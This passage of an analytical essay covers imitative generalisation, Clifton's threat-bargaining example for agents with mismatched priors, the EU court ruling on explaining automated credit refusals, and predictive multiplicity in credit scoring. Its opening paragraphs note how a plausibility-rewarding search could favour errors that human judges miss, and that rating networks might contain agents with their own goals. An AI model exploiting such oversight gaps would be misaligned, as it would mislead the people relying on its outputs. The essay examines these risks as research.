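The PFN experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside catastrophes. Those networks had almost unlimited training examples and an exactly defined target, yet still disagreed on several percent of real cases. A model trained to imitate human judgement would have far fewer examples, because people have to supply them.

A harmful text might also look plausible. If human judges are badly wrong about one text in a million, a search through a billion will encounter about a thousand such texts. The fourth step would not penalise a text that is accurate about the past and misleading about the future. Christiano's defence is that the text serves only to help people make predictions and the networks are rewarded only for imitating people, so there is no incentive for either to contain anything that people couldn't read. This removes one incentive for hidden content, but a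 search that rewards plausibility will still favour errors that people fail to notice. If the original learner might contain an agent with its own goals, the networks that rate the texts might contain one too.

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as a research proposal more than an algorithm, and neither her account nor Christiano's reports an experiment. The closest evidence is the urinary tract infection study, in which plain sentences shifted a prior. However, a language model replaced the human judges in that study, and it only had to supply weights for a small linear model.

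### Agents that bargain with different priors

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer can choose a prior independently. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) raises the concern that two agents with individually reasonable priors may do badly when they interact.

In Clifton's example, one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens severe harm if it refuses. Some Threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat and others can't, and the Target doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose giving in would cost the Target 20 and suffering the harm would cost it 100. The Target should give in if it puts the probability of a binding threat above 20%. A Threatener that can bind itself will do so only if it expects the Target to give in, because carrying out the threat is costly for it too. The outcome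 depends on the Target's probability and on what the Threatener thinks that probability is:

| Threatener's estimate of the Target's probability | Target's actual probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | the Target gives in |
| 10% | 10% | no binding threat |
| 10% | 30% | no binding threat |
| 30% | 10% | the Target refuses and suffers the harm |

Only the last row ends in the outcome that is worst for both agents. That outcome can't happen if the agents share a prior and know that they do. Strictly, the Threatener only needs to know the Target's prior, but it may not be able to learn that prior. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses how identifiability problems can stop agents from forming accurate beliefs about one another.

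Clifton therefore suggests that developers coordinate before they deploy their agents. They could build one agent together or agree on all the relevant features of several. More modestly, they could agree on a procedure for high-stakes disputes. For example, they could choose in advance a formula that measures how well each agent's probability fits the evidence both sides have seen, and have their agents use the best-fitting one. Averaging the probabilities the agents report wouldn't work, because the Target would gain by reporting a low one.

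The developers' interests conflict over which prior to share, because the Target gives in at 30% and is left alone at 10%. Each would also need to know that the other's agent uses the agreed prior. Past refusals may not show this, since agents with different priors can make the same choices if they also value the outcomes differently, as with policies A and B.

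## Justifying a decision when equally good models disagree

People affected by a policy's decisions usually don't know any of the assumptions behind them, whereas developers who choose a prior know at least one. In the European Union, the people affected can demand an explanation. The EU's highest court specified what that explanation must contain in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

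### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient.

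The company disclosed nothing further, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK sued to have it enforced. The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

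The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's account. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

When the Vienna court asked for guidance, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, but the system's complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different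 personal data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the actual result differed from the "equal weighting" one.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much a customer such as CK may see, and it may withhold the formula. The ruling found that an Austrian law generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

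### Whether the AI Act adds a right

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, for significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. Under the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it should matter most when a person decides with the help of a score. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

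It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the day the Act began to apply generally. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that the provisions that were not postponed apply from that day. On this reading, Article 86 already applies.

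However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly. A credit-scoring system on sale today would therefore seem to fall outside Article 86 until it is significantly redesigned. Until a court settles the point, a customer in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

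### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Suppose two yes-or-no models each make the wrong decision on 10% of applicants. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same people, and disagree on 20% of applicants if their errors don't overlap. In general, if both are wrong on a share b of applicants, they disagree on 20% − 2b, or 18% if their errors are independent.

Whenever two yes-or-no models disagree, exactly one of them is right. Because the two have the same error rate, each is right for half of the people they disagree on. Out of 1,000 applicants, up to 200 could receive a decision that depends on which model the company happened to choose, and for those people, neither model is more accurate than a coin flip.

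A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data held back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics. Models that looked equivalent on the usual test could behave very differently in the conditions where people would use them. The rules "go right" and "go to the coin" are a simple example.

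Predictive multiplicity concerns decisions about individuals, and it can arise even when conditions stay the same. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), a problem has predictive multiplicity if a competing model comes within a small margin of the best model's error rate but gives at least one person a different answer. One common measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of people whose decision would change if the company switched to a single competing model. Another, ambiguity, is the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one competing model.

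Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. Suppose a company uses one of ten models, each wrong about a different tenth of the applicants. Switching to any other model changes 20% of the decisions, but every applicant would get a different decision from at least one of the other models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting a person only if their score changes by at least a chosen amount. It points out that if a company declined to decide whenever a competing model gave a conflicting answer, ambiguity would also be the share of cases left undecided, which is all of them in the ten-model example.

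Marx and colleagues made the foundational measurements in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), which examined predictions of whether people would commit another crime. They found a model that performed within 1% of the baseline but gave 17% of people a prediction that conflicted with the baseline's. They had searched for the model that disagreed most, so 17% is a worst case, and ordinary retraining may change fewer decisions. For example, the retrained prior-data fitted networks in the last section disagreed on less than a tenth of real cases.

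An agent that acts over many steps can have the same problem in a less visible form. In experiments for *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in which features they rely on. Showing that two policies behave identically is harder than comparing two lists of predictions, because chance can make a single policy succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

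### What would the company have to justify?

Two invented scorecards illustrate what an applicant might want to know. The applicant is 28, has lived at her address for three years, and needs 50 points to get a contract. Each scorecard is wrong on 10% of applicants.

| | Points per year at the address | Points per year of age over 18 | Her total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard X | 10 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
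| Scorecard Y | 5 | 4 | 55 | accept |

The company uses X. She could ask which factors led to the refusal, whether the company can defend the weights, or why it uses X when Y is just as accurate. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

The company can answer the question about factors by running X again with different data. One more year at her address would have given her 50 points and a contract. This is the kind of explanation the court suggested, and the company can give it without recovering an implicit prior. It is easier than predicting how the medical AI would treat patients on a second drug, because it only requires running the model on different inputs and observing the results.

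A learned model with many inputs makes this harder. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 30 ways to change one of them, 435 ways to change two and 4,060 ways to change three. Many of these changes might reverse a refusal, and the company could mention only the ones that make it look reasonable. Other changes produce applicants who hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with a long record of paying rent. The model's answers for such people depend mostly on its inductive bias, so an equally accurate model might give different ones.

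A recovered rule could summarise the model's responses better than a few selected examples, but only if it is the rule the model "actually applied". A rule that fits only past decisions may be wrong about what the model would have decided with different data, as with the two treatment policies that acted alike until their costs changed. The policies Gross and colleagues studied also show that a record of identical actions can leave open which features mattered. A language model's own report of the weights it applied needs to be checked in the same way.

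To defend the weights, the company has to separate its estimate of the risk from its tolerance for risk. Suppose it earns €30 from a customer who pays and loses €120 on one who doesn't. It breaks even when the probability of default is 30/(30 + 120), or 20%. If the company refuses the applicant when her true risk is 12%, it may have overestimated her risk at 24%, perhaps because it assumes too much about people with her background. Or it may have estimated her risk correctly but refused everyone above 10%, as if a default were nine times as bad as losing a good customer, when it is four times as bad.

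The applicant could answer an inflated estimate with evidence that she pays her bills, but she would have to challenge an overcautious threshold by arguing that the company's policy is unreasonable. If the rule gave the estimate and the threshold separately, she would know which objection to make. As in the patient example, the refusal alone doesn't show which is at fault, but the company could make it possible to tell by setting the threshold itself and publishing it.

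Even then, the rule would only describe the weights. It wouldn't settle whether a company may legally or morally hold a short stay at an address against someone. Asking whether the model is fair by its own standards doesn't help either, since Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour can't establish this.

A perfect account of X also can't explain why the company didn't use Y. To explain that, the company would have to train or search for competing models and check how they treat the same applicant. Marx and colleagues argue that evidence of conflicting predictions would guard against "unwarranted rationalization". The applicant might accept that three years at an address is too short until she learns that an equally accurate scorecard would have given her the contract.

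The company could break the tie with another criterion, such as how evenly a model's errors fall across groups. That gives a reason to reject some of the models, but often leaves more than one. In one case, Marx and colleagues found 102 competing models that were also within 1% of the best on the second criterion.

Combining models is another option. In the example with ten models, a majority vote would be right about everyone, because only one model errs on each applicant. Real models share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Gross and colleagues found that ensembles built from their equivalent policies performed better under distribution shifts than individual policies. But a vote among many models is harder to explain to a customer than one scorecard, and someone still has to choose which models to include.

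The ruling in CK's case doesn't require any of this, because it concerns the procedure the company applied, not the alternatives it could have chosen. A company could meet its legal duty to explain a refusal and still have no good reason for preferring the model that produced it.

### Visible weights or tested outcomes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should come from models simple enough for people to read. If many models are equally accurate, some of them may well be simple, and a company that uses one doesn't have to reconstruct its reasons afterwards. Anyone who can see scorecard X can work out what would have changed the decision and object to the ten points per year.

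This answers the question about factors and lets people argue about the weights, but the choice of model is still just as arbitrary. X and Y are both simple, and the competing models that Marx and colleagues compared were linear, with weights that anyone could read. Simple models can disagree because their inputs overlap. If older applicants have usually lived longer at their addresses, a rule that gives points for age and one that gives points for a long stay may fit the data almost equally well, but they will score older people who have just moved differently. For tasks such as reading scans, a simple model may also be less accurate than a neural network, so choosing it for its visible weights could lead to more wrong diagnoses.

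The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should instead put reliability ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how, and experienced clinicians can't always explain their decisions. On this view, a complex model deserves trust if it has been reliable in careful tests, and an explanation that only sounds good is a poor substitute for that evidence.

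A credit model can be accurate overall and still wrongly refuse many people, so it matters which outcomes the company tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, and a model accepts 50 of those and refuses 50 applicants who would have paid. It is 90% accurate, yet half of the people it refuses should have received a contract. Accepting everybody would also be 90% accurate. The company may not notice its wrongful refusals, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have paid. To measure them, it would have to give contracts to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects. It would also have to test under the conditions where it plans to use the model, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal scores on the usual test can perform differently under other conditions.

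A thorough test justifies relying on a model in general, but it does little to justify a decision to an applicant about whom equally reliable models disagree. Doctors with equally good records also disagree about patients, and people tolerate that partly because a patient can ask for a second opinion. An applicant refused by one phone company can do the same only if another company uses a different model. If all the companies buy their scores from the same supplier, they will probably all refuse her.
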